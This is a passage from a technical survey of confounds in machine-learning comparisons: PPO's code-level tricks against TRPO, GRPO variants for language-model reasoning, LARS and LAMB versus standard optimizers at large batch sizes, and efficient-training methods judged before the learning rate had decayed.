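Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy past the limit, but the policy can still go past it. At the start of each round $\rho$ is 1 everywhere, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping, and a high learning rate can carry the policy well past the limit. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with PPO, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit. The average KL divergence, a measure of the policy change that clipping was meant to control, stayed within TRPO's bound, but its course depended on the extra code. It tended to rise through training without that code, and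 peaked halfway and then fell with it.

### Nine additions in PPO's code

Engstrom and colleagues found that the standard PPO implementation, in OpenAI's Baselines library, contains nine additions that the PPO paper described only as side details or not at all.

| Addition | Effect |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Stops adjusting a value prediction once it has moved more than $\varepsilon$ towards its target |
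| Reward scaling | Divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running, discounted sum of rewards |
| Orthogonal initialization | Replaces the default starting weights with orthogonal matrices, scaled differently in each layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate of the Adam optimizer during the run, on some tasks |
| Reward clipping | Limits rewards to a range such as −10 to 10 |
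| Observation normalization | Rescales the agent's inputs to mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Observation clipping | Limits those inputs to a range, usually −10 to 10 |
| Hyperbolic tangent activations | Squeeze the values passed between layers into the range −1 to 1 |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds 0.5 |

Some of these details depend on one another. Value clipping uses the same $\varepsilon$ as the policy objective, although value predictions are in units of reward. If an agent expects a total reward of several hundred, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ limits its prediction to a tiny change per round. Reward scaling shrinks the predictions enough that 0.2 is a sizable change.

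Engstrom and colleagues first tested PPO with all 16 on/off combinations of the top four additions in the table, using two simulated robots. For each combination, they tuned the learning rate separately and trained five agents. Reward scaling, initialization and the annealed learning-rate schedule each had a large effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest reward.

### Rewards for all four combinations

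The main experiment tests PPO and TRPO, each with and without the additions. PPO-M (for "minimal") is PPO without them, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them. Because TRPO has no policy learning rate to anneal, TRPO+ can vary its KL limit over the run instead. The table gives the mean reward on three simulated robots, with 95 percent confidence intervals and at least 80 agents per entry.

| Combination | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
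|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with additions | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) | 806 (785–827) |
| PPO-M, without | 2,735 (2,602–2,866) | 2,142 (2,008–2,279) | 674 (656–695) |
| TRPO+, with additions | 3,050 (2,976–3,126) | 2,466 (2,381–2,549) | 1,030 (979–1,083) |
| TRPO, without | 2,791 (2,709–2,873) | 2,043 (1,948–2,136) | 586 (576–596) |

In the usual comparison, PPO has the additions and TRPO does not, and PPO leads by 501, 470 and 220 points on the three tasks. When neither has them, PPO trails by 56 on Walker2d and leads by 99 and 88 on the other two. When both have them, PPO leads by 242 and 47 on the first two tasks but trails by 224 on Humanoid.

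Engstrom and colleagues summarize this with two measures. "Average algorithmic improvement" is the larger of the two gaps between algorithms when the code is the same, and "average code-level improvement" is the larger of the two gains from adding the code. Both are maxima, despite their names. The algorithmic figures are 242, 99 and 224, and the code-level figures are 557, 421 and 444 (the Hopper rewards in the table give 423, not 421). With true averages, the code's effect is even larger relative to the algorithm's. Switching from TRPO to PPO changes the reward by an average of 93, 73 and −68, while adding the code raises it by 408, 397 and 288.

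The paper goes too far in concluding that the core algorithm has no significant effect once the implementation details are the same. On Humanoid, TRPO+ beats PPO by 28 percent, and their confidence intervals are far apart. Some of that lead may come from unequal tuning, because the search for TRPO+ also covered which implementation details to add, whereas PPO took its configuration from OpenAI's library. But TRPO+'s tuning advantage can't explain why PPO beats PPO-M on all three tasks.

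Engstrom and colleagues also removed clipping from PPO and searched for the best set of additions without it. This version beat PPO-M on every task. It roughly matched full PPO on Humanoid, with 831 points, and came close on Hopper, with 2,371, but fell well short on Walker2d, with 2,867. Its best policy learning rates were 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's. Smaller steps probably had some of the same effect as clipping, so re-running this version at PPO's learning rate could have made clipping look much more important than it is.

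### What a crossed design can and cannot separate

A crossed, or factorial, design tests every combination of the factors. For two factors, the reward can be written as

$$R = \mu + \alpha a + \kappa c + \iota\, a c$$

where $a$ is 1 for PPO and 0 for TRPO, and $c$ is 1 with the additions and 0 without. The last coefficient, $\iota$, is the interaction, the part of the reward that appears only when PPO and the additions occur together. The four mean rewards determine the four coefficients:

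| Task | TRPO alone ($\mu$) | PPO's effect ($\alpha$) | Additions' effect ($\kappa$) | Interaction ($\iota$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | −56 | 259 | 298 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 99 | 423 | −52 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 88 | 444 | −312 |

A common alternative is to start from the full method and remove one part at a time. Removing the additions from PPO measures only the sum $\kappa + \iota$, which is 132 on Humanoid. This makes the additions look modestly useful, although they raise TRPO's reward by 444. Removing one part at a time can even make two valuable parts look useless if either can substitute for the other.

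A crossed design can measure the interaction between the algorithm and the implementation details, but it can't divide that interaction between them. Suppose someone turns TRPO into PPO on Walker2d. If they add PPO's implementation details first, the details contribute 259 points of PPO's 501-point lead, or 52 percent. If they switch the algorithm first, the details contribute 557 points, or 111 percent, because the switch alone loses 56 points. Neither order is more correct, so no single percentage of the lead on this task is due to the implementation details, however precise the measurements are.

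The design also treats the additions as a single package. Testing every combination of the nine additions with both algorithms would take 1,024 configurations, each with its own learning-rate search and several seeds. Engstrom and colleagues stopped at four additions because they had limited computing power.

### Training tricks for language models

Algorithms derived from PPO now train language models to reason. The model is the policy, each token is an action, and a correct answer to a mathematics problem typically earns a reward of 1. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples several answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

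*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes each of the many named variants as GRPO with one or two parts swapped. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, counted 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that propose a general reinforcement-learning method for language models. Only 37 of these methods had reached any of seven major training libraries by October 2026.

Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation can alter which answers the model learns from. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 0.875 before the division and 2.65 after it. If four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5 before and 1 after. The division therefore raises the weight of a correct answer to the harder question from 1.75 to 2.65 times that of a correct answer to the easier one. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason.

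In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) isolated such changes in a single codebase. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems. They used both base models, which have only learned to predict text, and aligned models, which have had further training.

| Trick | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Raising PPO's upper clipping limit | Aligned models | Base models, where it sometimes did harm |
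| Weighting all tokens equally, not all answers | Base models | Aligned models, which mostly did worse |
| Omitting division by the standard deviation | Easy problems | Hard problems, where it made little difference |
| Ignoring answers cut off for length | Limit of about 8,000 tokens | Limit of about 20,000 tokens |

The effect of these tricks depends on the setting, so two papers that test the same trick on different models can report opposite results without either being wrong. Even the best upper clipping limit varied, from 0.32 for the aligned 4-billion-parameter model, the highest value tried, to 0.28 for the aligned 8-billion-parameter model.

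Liu and colleagues combined equal token weights with a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, and called the resulting method Lite PPO. On base models, it beat both GRPO and DAPO, a popular GRPO variant with more tricks. However, their setup specifies a single learning rate, $10^{-6}$, and a single seed, so the methods were compared at the same learning rate without tuning it for each one. They attribute the benefit of the batch-wide standard deviation to smaller gradients and less excessive updates. A lower learning rate might have given the rival methods some of the same benefit.

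The learning rate strongly affects GRPO training. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about 1 billion parameters trained for 80 steps with GRPO on school mathematics problems. At a rate of $10^{-5}$ it ended at 52.6 percent accuracy. At $3 \times 10^{-6}$ it was undertrained, reaching 45.4 percent and still improving, while at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ it diverged, peaking at 47.8 percent and then falling to 37.2 percent. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that, at a high rate, sampling more answers per question made a web-browsing agent fail sooner. A method that changes the number of answers may therefore need its own learning rate.

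### Adding and removing parts of a recipe

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 GPU-hours to test design choices, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate the highest accuracy the run could reach with unlimited training. Three runs of their final recipe gave an error margin of 0.02 for this estimate.

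Testing a design choice only by removing it from the final recipe can be misleading. For example, the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different token probabilities, which distorts the ratio $\rho$. Using higher numerical precision in the last layer reduces the mismatch. Adding this fix to an early version of the recipe raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing it from the final recipe made little difference. The final recipe uses a different loss, and Khatri and colleagues say the fix gives large gains with losses like those of GRPO and DAPO. The fix also helped the final recipe on a much larger model.

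The choice of loss followed the same pattern. Replacing DAPO's loss with one called CISPO raised the ceiling considerably in the early tests. Putting DAPO's loss back into the final recipe left the ceiling about the same but made training less efficient. Testing every combination of the recipe's eight components would take 256 runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each, or about 4.1 million GPU-hours, ten times what the whole study used.

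Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, instead kept the optimizer, learning rate and schedule the same for all methods. The study includes 20 variants of DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers instead of sampling new ones during training. With five seeds each on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, no variant beat plain DPO by a statistically significant margin. The best variant led by 4.1 points but missed the strict threshold Li used to account for the number of comparisons, so the result doesn't show that the variants are all equivalent.

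The only significant difference was a loss of 11.5 points for SimPO, which may be due to a shared setting. Li set the coefficient $\beta$ to 0.1 for both methods, but DPO multiplies it by a sum over all the tokens in an answer, while SimPO multiplies it by an average. In a 100-token answer, each token therefore has a weight of 0.1 in DPO's formula and 0.001 in SimPO's. The result is weak evidence against SimPO with a $\beta$ tuned for it.

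SimPO went from worst of the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion. Li attributes the change to model size, citing a two-by-two design that crosses size with full training or LoRA fine-tuning. But the design has no result for full training at 7 billion because the hardware couldn't run it. LoRA made almost no difference at 3 billion, which supports Li's explanation, but without the missing result nobody can measure the interaction between model size and training method.

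He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, asked whether elaborate recipes are necessary. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO with a raised clipping limit and a constant learning rate. The model averaged 54.87 percent on nine mathematics tests and needed about half the computation of ProRL-V2, which averaged 53.08 percent using nine training stages and changing hyperparameters. Adding a length penalty or a more lenient answer checker seemed to make the model worse. Simple settings can therefore compete with complex ones, but comparing whole recipes doesn't show which parts of ProRL-V2 were unnecessary.

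### Evaluation settings are a separate confound

A model's score depends on how researchers test it as well as how they train it. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. He and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 in training and 0.7 in testing. Changing the training temperature produces a different model, because it changes the answers that the model learns from. Anyone with the finished model can check the effect of the testing temperature without retraining, since it alters only the score.

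In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine published models. Changing the test temperature shifted accuracy by up to 15 percent, and changing another sampling setting shifted it by up to 8 percent. Repeating the test with different random seeds gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Results vary most on small tests such as AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Published evaluations had used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and between 1 and 64 answers per problem.

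Under uniform test conditions, most of the reported gains from reinforcement learning on small distilled models, which had already learned from a stronger model's answers, were no longer statistically significant. Later gains are too large to dismiss this way. He et al. started from one of the same distilled models and raised its average score across nine tests from 37.65 to 54.87 percent, sampling 32 answers per problem on six of them. Their 1.79-point lead over ProRL-V2 is less certain, because sampling many answers reduces the noise in testing but doesn't measure how much the result would change if they trained the model again with a different seed.

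## LARS and LAMB against standard optimizers at large batch sizes

LARS and LAMB are optimizers designed for training with very large batches. The papers that introduced them reported that they keep working at batch sizes where older optimizers lose accuracy or fail. LARS became the usual choice for ResNet-50 in the MLPerf speed competition, whose rules allowed only LARS or SGD with momentum for that task. Several language-model toolkits included LAMB. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) matched or exceeded the LARS and LAMB results with standard optimizers. The differences they had to track down were mostly in the learning-rate schedule, the tuning and the surrounding code.

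### Why large batches need larger steps

In a single training step, many chips can each compute the gradient on part of the batch, and the program averages the results before it updates the parameters. A batch of 32,768 spread over 1,024 chips leaves only 32 examples per chip, so large parallel systems need large batches to keep their chips fully used. If the number of epochs stays the same, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps and, with enough chips, nearly halves the training time.

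The saving is real only if the network still reaches the same quality in half the steps, which researchers call perfect scaling. Averaging over $B$ examples divides the variance of the gradient's random error by $B$. Once that error is small, further examples add little information. The critical batch size is the size beyond which doubling the batch no longer halves the steps needed. With LARS, ResNet-50 reaches the target accuracy in 64 epochs at a batch size of 32,768, but *Exploring the limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (2020) reports 88 epochs at 65,536. Doubling the batch cut the steps by only about 31 percent.

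With fewer steps, each step has to move the parameters further. Two steps at a learning rate of $\eta$ have about the same effect as one step at $2\eta$ on both batches combined, if the gradient hardly changes in between. The linear scaling rule therefore raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. At high learning rates, the gradient does change between steps, and training can diverge.

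You, Gitman and Ginsburg (2017), in *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks*, ran into this limit with AlexNet, an older image classifier. SGD with momentum reached 58.8 percent accuracy at a batch size of 512 and a learning rate of 0.02. For a batch size of 8,192, the linear rule prescribes a rate of 0.32, but training failed at 0.05. Their best accuracy at that batch size was 44.8 percent.

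### What layer-wise normalization does

Yang You and his co-authors traced the instability to differences between layers. They divided the length of each layer's weights, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares, by the length of its gradient. After one step, in a version of AlexNet with batch normalization, the ratio was 5.76 in the first layer and 1,345 in one of the last. At a learning rate of 0.1, a plain SGD step would change the first layer by 1.7 percent of its length and the later one by 0.007 percent. A single learning rate can therefore be too high for one layer and far too low for another.

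Layer-wise normalization gives every layer a step in proportion to its own length. *Navigating LLM Valley* writes the general rule as follows, where $u^{(l)}$ is the update that the underlying optimizer proposes for layer $l$:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{\|\theta^{(l)}\|}{\|u^{(l)}\| + \epsilon}, \qquad \theta^{(l)}_{t+1} = \theta^{(l)}_t - \eta_t\, r^{(l)}\, u^{(l)}$$

The length of $u^{(l)}$ cancels almost exactly, so each layer changes by a fraction $\eta_t$ of its length, and the gradient affects only the direction of the update. The factor $r$ is called the trust ratio. LARS applies this scaling to SGD with momentum, and LAMB applies it to AdamW. LARS also multiplies the ratio by a small constant, which is why its learning rates look so high. With a constant of 0.001 and a rate of 14, each layer changes by about 1.4 percent per step before momentum builds up.

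### The original evidence for LARS and LAMB

On AlexNet at a batch size of 8,192, LARS raised accuracy from 44.8 to 58.2 percent. Both methods had a short warmup, and the gap is too large to dismiss as noise. But adding batch normalization without LARS raised accuracy almost as much, to 58.0 percent. LARS reached 60.1 percent on this modified network, but it had five epochs of warmup and the momentum runs had none, so the warmup may explain part of the 2.1-point gap.

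The evidence on ResNet-50 was weaker. LARS reached 73.0 percent accuracy at a batch size of 16,384 and 72.3 percent at 32,768, compared with 73.0 percent for the baseline at 256. Yang You and colleagues reported no results for other optimizers at the two larger batch sizes, so the experiment could not show that LARS was necessary.

LAMB followed two years later. In *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning*, You, Li and colleagues (2019) used it to train BERT, a language model with about 300 million parameters that learns by filling in hidden words. They fine-tuned the model to answer questions about short texts and measured its F1 score, which reflects how closely its answers match the correct ones. The published BERT model scored 90.4, while the models trained with LAMB scored between 91.1 and 91.9 at every batch size from 512 to 32,768. Using 1,024 chips instead of 16 made training 49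 times as fast, and a mixed schedule with a batch size of 65,536 in the first phase cut training time to 76 minutes.

They wrote that AdamW stopped scaling at a batch size of 16,384, where it scored only about 88. They list nine AdamW tuning runs, which combined three learning rates (0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003) with three warmup lengths. Four of the runs diverged.

They searched much more widely on ResNet-50, yet the schedule still had a larger effect than the choice of optimizer. These are the best accuracies at a batch size of 16,384 after 90 epochs:

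| Optimizer | Without the added schedule (%) | With 5 epochs of warmup and step decay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adagrad, an older adaptive method | 55.38 | 72.01 |
| Adam | 66.04 | 73.48 |
| AdamW | 67.27 | 73.07 |
| SGD with momentum | – | 75.20 |

LAMB scored 76.66 percent with a different schedule, ten epochs of warmup followed by a linear decay. Adding a schedule had improved the adaptive baselines by 6 to 17 points, so changing the schedule again might well have closed some of the remaining 3-point gap between Adam and LAMB. The paper's tables don't include Adam with LAMB's schedule at this batch size.

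### Matching LARS on ResNet-50

Nado and colleagues started from the fastest published LARS result at a batch size of 32,768, which comes from *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (2019). Its pipeline trains ResNet-50 for 2,512 steps, with a target of 75.9 percent validation accuracy. They kept the network and data processing but replaced LARS with Nesterov momentum, which gives the newest gradient more weight than ordinary momentum does. Extensive tuning produced Configuration A. They then returned as many settings as possible to the LARS values while still reaching the target, which produced Configuration B. Each column below summarizes 50 runs.

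| | Nesterov, A | Nesterov, B | LARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median validation accuracy (%) | 75.97 | 75.92 | 75.97 |
| Runs that reached 75.9% | 34 | 29 | 35 |
| Peak learning rate | 7.05 | 7.05 | 29 |
| Momentum | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.929 |
| Warmup steps | 638 | 706 | 706 |
| Warmup power | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.000058 | 0.000058 | 0.0001 |
| Label smoothing | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
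| Starting scale of each block's last batch normalization | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |

Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct class. The last row concerns the blocks of layers in a ResNet, each of which adds its result to its input. With a starting scale of 0, every block initially passes its input through unchanged. Nesterov momentum needed a starting scale between 0 and 1.

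Configuration B has only a few differences, but finding them took a lot of work. The searches that Nado and colleagues document total more than 900 training runs. They could also read the LARS pipeline's open-source code, where they found several tricks that papers seldom mention. For example, the pipeline exempts the biases and batch normalization parameters from the penalty on large weights, and updates them with ordinary momentum instead of LARS.

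Nado and colleagues call the exemption from the penalty extremely important for both optimizers. Applying the penalty to every parameter in Configuration A lowered the median below the target. So did changing the starting scale to 1, or computing batch normalization over groups of 256 images instead of 64. Each change lowered the median by 0.1 to 0.3 points. A researcher who had copied only the settings described in the LARS paper would have concluded that Nesterov momentum can't match LARS.

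### The warmup reversal

The warmup power $p$ in the table determines how the learning rate rises over the first $t_w$ steps:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\text{peak}} \left(\frac{t}{t_w}\right)^{p}$$

With $p = 1$ the rise is linear. With $p = 2$ it is quadratic, so the rate starts more slowly and is at 25 percent of its peak halfway through the warmup, instead of 50. The warmup takes up 28 percent of this short run. Switching from a linear to a quadratic warmup lowers the sum of the learning rates over the run by about 12 percent if the peak stays the same.

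Nado and colleagues ran both optimizers with both warmups, 50 times each, without retuning anything else:

| Warmup | Nesterov momentum, B (%) | LARS (%) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75.79 | 75.97 | LARS, by 0.18 |
| Quadratic | 75.92 | 75.69 | Nesterov, by 0.23 |
| Each optimizer's better one | 75.92 | 75.97 | LARS, by 0.05 |

The warmup schedule that the two optimizers share determines which one wins. Only LARS reaches the target when both use the linear warmup, and only Nesterov momentum reaches it when both use the quadratic warmup. Either comparison would be matched, with 50 runs per optimizer, and more runs would only make a laboratory more confident in its result. When each optimizer gets the warmup that suits it, the gap in accuracy shrinks to 0.05 percentage points, or about 25 of the 50,000 validation images.

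LARS probably needs a different warmup because its step size depends on the trust ratio as well as the scheduled learning rate, and the trust ratio changes during training as the weights and gradients change. Nado and colleagues suggest that the implicit step sizes of the two optimizers evolve differently, although they did not measure this.

### Faults in BERT's Adam code

For BERT, Nado and colleagues kept the LAMB paper's setup and tuned Adam separately for the two training phases, first on short texts, then on longer ones. They tuned the learning rate, both averaging settings, weight decay and the shape of the schedule. Thirty trials per phase were enough, except for the second phase at a batch size of 65,536, which took 130.

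| Batch size | Steps | LAMB, F1 | Adam, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 15,625 | 91.48 | 91.58 |
| 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 90.58 | 91.04 |
| 65,536 throughout | 7,818 | – | 90.46 |

These scores refute the claim that Adam cannot train BERT at batch sizes above 16,384. They are weaker evidence that Adam is better than LAMB. Adam's lead of 0.10 at a batch size of 32,768 is small compared with the 0.34 that You and colleagues added to one LAMB score just by adjusting the fine-tuning learning rate. Adam's lower pretraining loss, 1.277 against 1.342, is more convincing. However, LAMB's settings came from a scaling rule and Adam's from a search, so this time the tuning favored Adam.

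Adam's best learning rate in the first phase was 0.00059 at a batch size of 32,768 and 0.0014 at 65,536, about two and nearly five times the highest rate listed for AdamW in the LAMB paper. Raising the rate alone would probably not have improved those AdamW runs, because at a batch size of 16,384, a rate of 0.0003 already did worse than 0.0002. Other settings had to change too, such as weight decay, whose best value at 32,768 was 0.31, about 30 times LAMB's default of 0.01.

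Nado and colleagues also found two faults in the official BERT code that the earlier Adam baseline had used. The first was that its version of Adam omitted bias correction, the division that makes up for running averages that start at zero. Apart from the small constant $\epsilon$, leaving it out multiplies every update by

$$\frac{1-\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

With the usual values $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, this factor is 3.2 at the first step, peaks at 6.6 at step 12 and is still 3.2 at step 100. A long warmup limits the damage because the learning rate is still low during these steps. In a 3,125-step warmup, step 100 should use 3 percent of the peak rate, but without the correction the effective rate is 10 percent of the peak.

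Judging by the formulas, this fault probably hurt Adam much more than LAMB. The correction factor is the same for every parameter, and LAMB divides each layer's update by its own length, so the factor cancels except for its effect on the balance between the update and weight decay. You et al. had removed bias correction from LAMB and seen no loss of accuracy. Their test was sound for LAMB, but it didn't show that Adam could do without the correction.

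The second fault was a jump in the learning-rate schedule. The code started the decay at step 0 but didn't apply it until the warmup ended, when the rate dropped from its peak to the value the decay had reached by then. With linear decay, the rate fell by a fraction equal to the warmup's share of the run. At a batch size of 512, where You and colleagues set the warmup to 1/320 of the run, the drop would be 0.3 percent. In the first phase at a batch size of 32,768, with 3,125 warmup steps out of 14,063, it would be 22 percent. Nado and colleagues counted more than 3,000 copies of this code on GitHub. They think both faults probably contributed to the earlier Adam results, but they didn't measure the effect of each.

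### A looser step budget

Keeping the number of epochs fixed as the batch size grows requires perfect scaling. Near the critical batch size, an optimizer can achieve this only with a finely tuned schedule, and few combinations of settings work. Nado and colleagues therefore repeated the ResNet-50 experiment at the same batch size of 32,768, but with 6,000 steps instead of 2,512. They used a plain cosine schedule and tuned only the initial learning rate and the weight decay or penalty. The table gives medians over five seeds.

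| Optimizer for the weights | Optimizer for biases and batch normalization | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov momentum | Nesterov momentum | 76.7 |
| LARS | Momentum | 76.9 |
| LARS | LARS | 76.9 |
| Adam, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | Adam | 76.2 |
| Adam, $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ | Adam | 76.4 |
| LAMB | LAMB | 27.3 |
| LAMB | Adam, either $\epsilon$ | 76.3 |

All but one of these combinations beat the 75.9 percent target, and those that did are within 0.7 points of each other. The extra steps let a run with a mediocre schedule catch up, because accuracy improves only slowly near the end of training. LARS still leads Nesterov momentum by 0.2 points, but the result depends much less on details such as the warmup power than it did under the tight budget, where one bad choice was enough to miss the target.

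The exception is LAMB applied to all parameters, which scored 27.3 percent. Most of its trials diverged, and only 25 of 67 finished. You et al. had reported 76.42 percent for LAMB on ResNet-50 at the same batch size, so their code probably exempted some parameters. Their paper doesn't mention this, so a practitioner who followed its formula literally could get similarly poor results.

The longer runs also help explain why large batches appeared to need special optimizers. Yang You and colleagues argued in the LAMB paper that ignoring the gradient's size does little harm when the batch is large, because the gradient's direction is then reliable. Nado and colleagues reply that nothing in the formula for LARS or LAMB relates to batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, which should make optimization easier, and results get worse only because a fixed number of epochs allows fewer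 updates. An experiment in the LARS paper supports this. On AlexNet with batch normalization, accuracy with LARS fell from 60.2 percent at a batch size of 512 to 57.8 percent at 32,768. Training for 200 epochs instead of 100 brought it back to 59.9 percent.

### Training accuracy and validation accuracy disagree

In the 2,512-step runs, Nesterov momentum reached 78.97 percent accuracy on the training images, compared with 78.07 percent for LARS. LARS was very slightly ahead on the validation images, at 75.97 percent to 75.93. An optimizer is meant to lower the training loss, and by that standard Nesterov momentum did better. A method that fits the training data less closely but does as well on new data is acting as a regularizer, which limits how much a network adapts to peculiarities of its training examples. Nado and colleagues suggest that layer-wise normalization may be better described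 as a regularizer. If so, LARS should be compared with other regularizers.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of layer-wise normalization, because the two optimizers also had different regularization settings. Nesterov momentum had a 42 percent lower penalty on large weights, which tends to raise training accuracy, but its stronger label smoothing may have lowered it. Doing so would require comparing the optimizers across the same range of penalties and label smoothing.

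Nado and colleagues say they are not claiming that Nesterov momentum is better than LARS. More tuning would probably improve either one, and nobody knows how much effort went into the LARS settings, which competitors had refined over successive MLPerf rounds. They also didn't test Nesterov momentum at a batch size of 65,536, where it may lose efficiency faster or more slowly than LARS. They conclude only that the tasks and batch sizes they re-ran provide no evidence that LARS and LAMB scale better than standard optimizers, and their results support this well.

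### Batch size and optimizer choice since 2021

The original claim still appears in the literature despite its refutation. *LionVote* (2026), which proposes another layer-wise method, describes LAMB as enabling large-batch training where standard Adam degrades. *MERIT* (2025) builds on LAMB's trust ratio for language models and addresses the growth of very large values inside the attention layers, which the ratio does not prevent.

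*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure the critical batch size, developed by Merrill and colleagues. Their method takes a checkpoint from a run and continues training from it with several larger batches. The critical size is the largest batch whose loss still matches the original run's after the same number of tokens. This size starts small, grows rapidly and then levels off, so a batch that is wasteful early in a run may be efficient later. The method multiplies the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$ when the batch grows $k$-fold, and assumes this rule is right. If a different rate would work better, the measured critical size is too small.

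Rules for adjusting hyperparameters to batch size are unreliable. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* tested hundreds of them for Muon, using AdamW for some parameters. On a language model, the best single rule kept the learning rates fixed and raised Muon's weight decay in proportion to the batch size. On small images, the best rule multiplied the learning rates by the square root of the batch ratio and kept weight decay fixed. LAMB's settings for larger batches came from a square-root rule, so its success without retuning on BERT and ResNet-50 doesn't guarantee success on other tasks.

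The same study retuned five optimizers at each of four batch sizes, always training on about 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP, which like Shampoo rescales whole matrices of gradients, had the lowest loss at batches from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012. At 2 million tokens it fell to third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. Muon and Shampoo also changed places, but neither led the other by as much as 0.004. An earlier comparison, using a different model and a different version of SOAP, found that SOAP's advantage over Shampoo grows with batch size.

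The study proves for a simple case that a ranking can reverse in this way even with perfect tuning. SGD moves slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Newton's method divides each part of the gradient by the local curvature, which speeds up progress in flat directions but also amplifies the noise there. With small batches, the gradient is noisy and there are many steps, so SGD's slowness does less harm than the noise Newton's method amplifies. Newton's method performs better with large batches because there is little noise and there are few steps.

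Batch size can therefore change which optimizer is best, though LARS and LAMB turned out to be poor evidence of this. A tuned re-run at one batch size supports a conclusion only about that size. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) and *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) report that Muon's advantage over AdamW grows with batch size, which complicates the dispute over Muon as well.

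## Efficient training methods judged before the baseline's learning rate had decayed

Many methods aim to train an equally good language model with less computation. Some use less computation per step by running only part of the network. Others try to learn more from each step by choosing better examples or computing a better update. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) retested six of these methods in *No Train No Gain*. They point out that the original papers on four of them (layer stacking, layer dropping, selective backprop and Sophia) had compared results partway through training, before the baseline's learning rate had finished falling. Most of the gains disappeared when the baseline's learning rate was scheduled to finish falling just as the training budget ran out.

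### Why the loss falls late in a schedule

A model with one parameter shows how much loss a high learning rate can hide. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, so that the best value of $x$ is 0, and every gradient carries random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. With SGD at a constant rate $\eta$, $x$ never settles at 0. Its average loss levels off at

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2\,(2-\eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{4}$$

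More steps at the same learning rate don't reduce this remaining loss, but cutting the rate to a tenth removes about 90 percent of it. In a similar simulation, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports an average loss over the last 50 steps of 0.2142 at a constant rate and 0.0025 with step decay.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, compare the loss to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. A high learning rate moves the parameters quickly down the river but also bounces them up the hillsides, which raises the loss and hides the progress until the rate falls. Wen, Li and colleagues prove that training behaves this way if the loss has this shape, and they conjecture that language models' losses do.

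Multiplying an unfinished run's loss by a fixed factor would correct it only if decay always lowered the loss by the same proportion. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a constant reduction of 2.45 percent in models that generate text by gradually removing noise from it. But *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that the reduction grew with the learning rate, training length and model size, and was generally larger for small batches. The effects of learning rate and batch size fit the formula above, since smaller batches have noisier gradients. If the reduction varies with the learning rate, no single factor can correct a comparison between methods that use different learning rates.

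Comparing both runs at the same stage of the same schedule distorts the result less. On a model with 100 million parameters, *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) ranked several warmup lengths just before decay and again after it, and the order mostly stayed the same. *ZEMA* (2026), which proposes a new optimizer, warns that its mid-schedule results differ from those of a run scheduled to end at that point, but argues that the comparison is still fair because both optimizers use the same schedule. Such comparisons are less reliable when the optimizers differ a lot, because their loss curves can cross during decay. In their 2025 optimizer study, Wen and colleagues suspect that one published comparison favored Muon over AdamW because neither learning rate had fully decayed.

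### A method whose steps cost 25 percent less

Suppose a baseline trains for 100,000 steps in 100 hours, with its learning rate decaying linearly to zero. A new method also trains for 100,000 steps, but each takes 25 percent less time, so it finishes in 75 hours. Both end at about the same loss. A plot of loss against time will show the new method well ahead at 75 hours.

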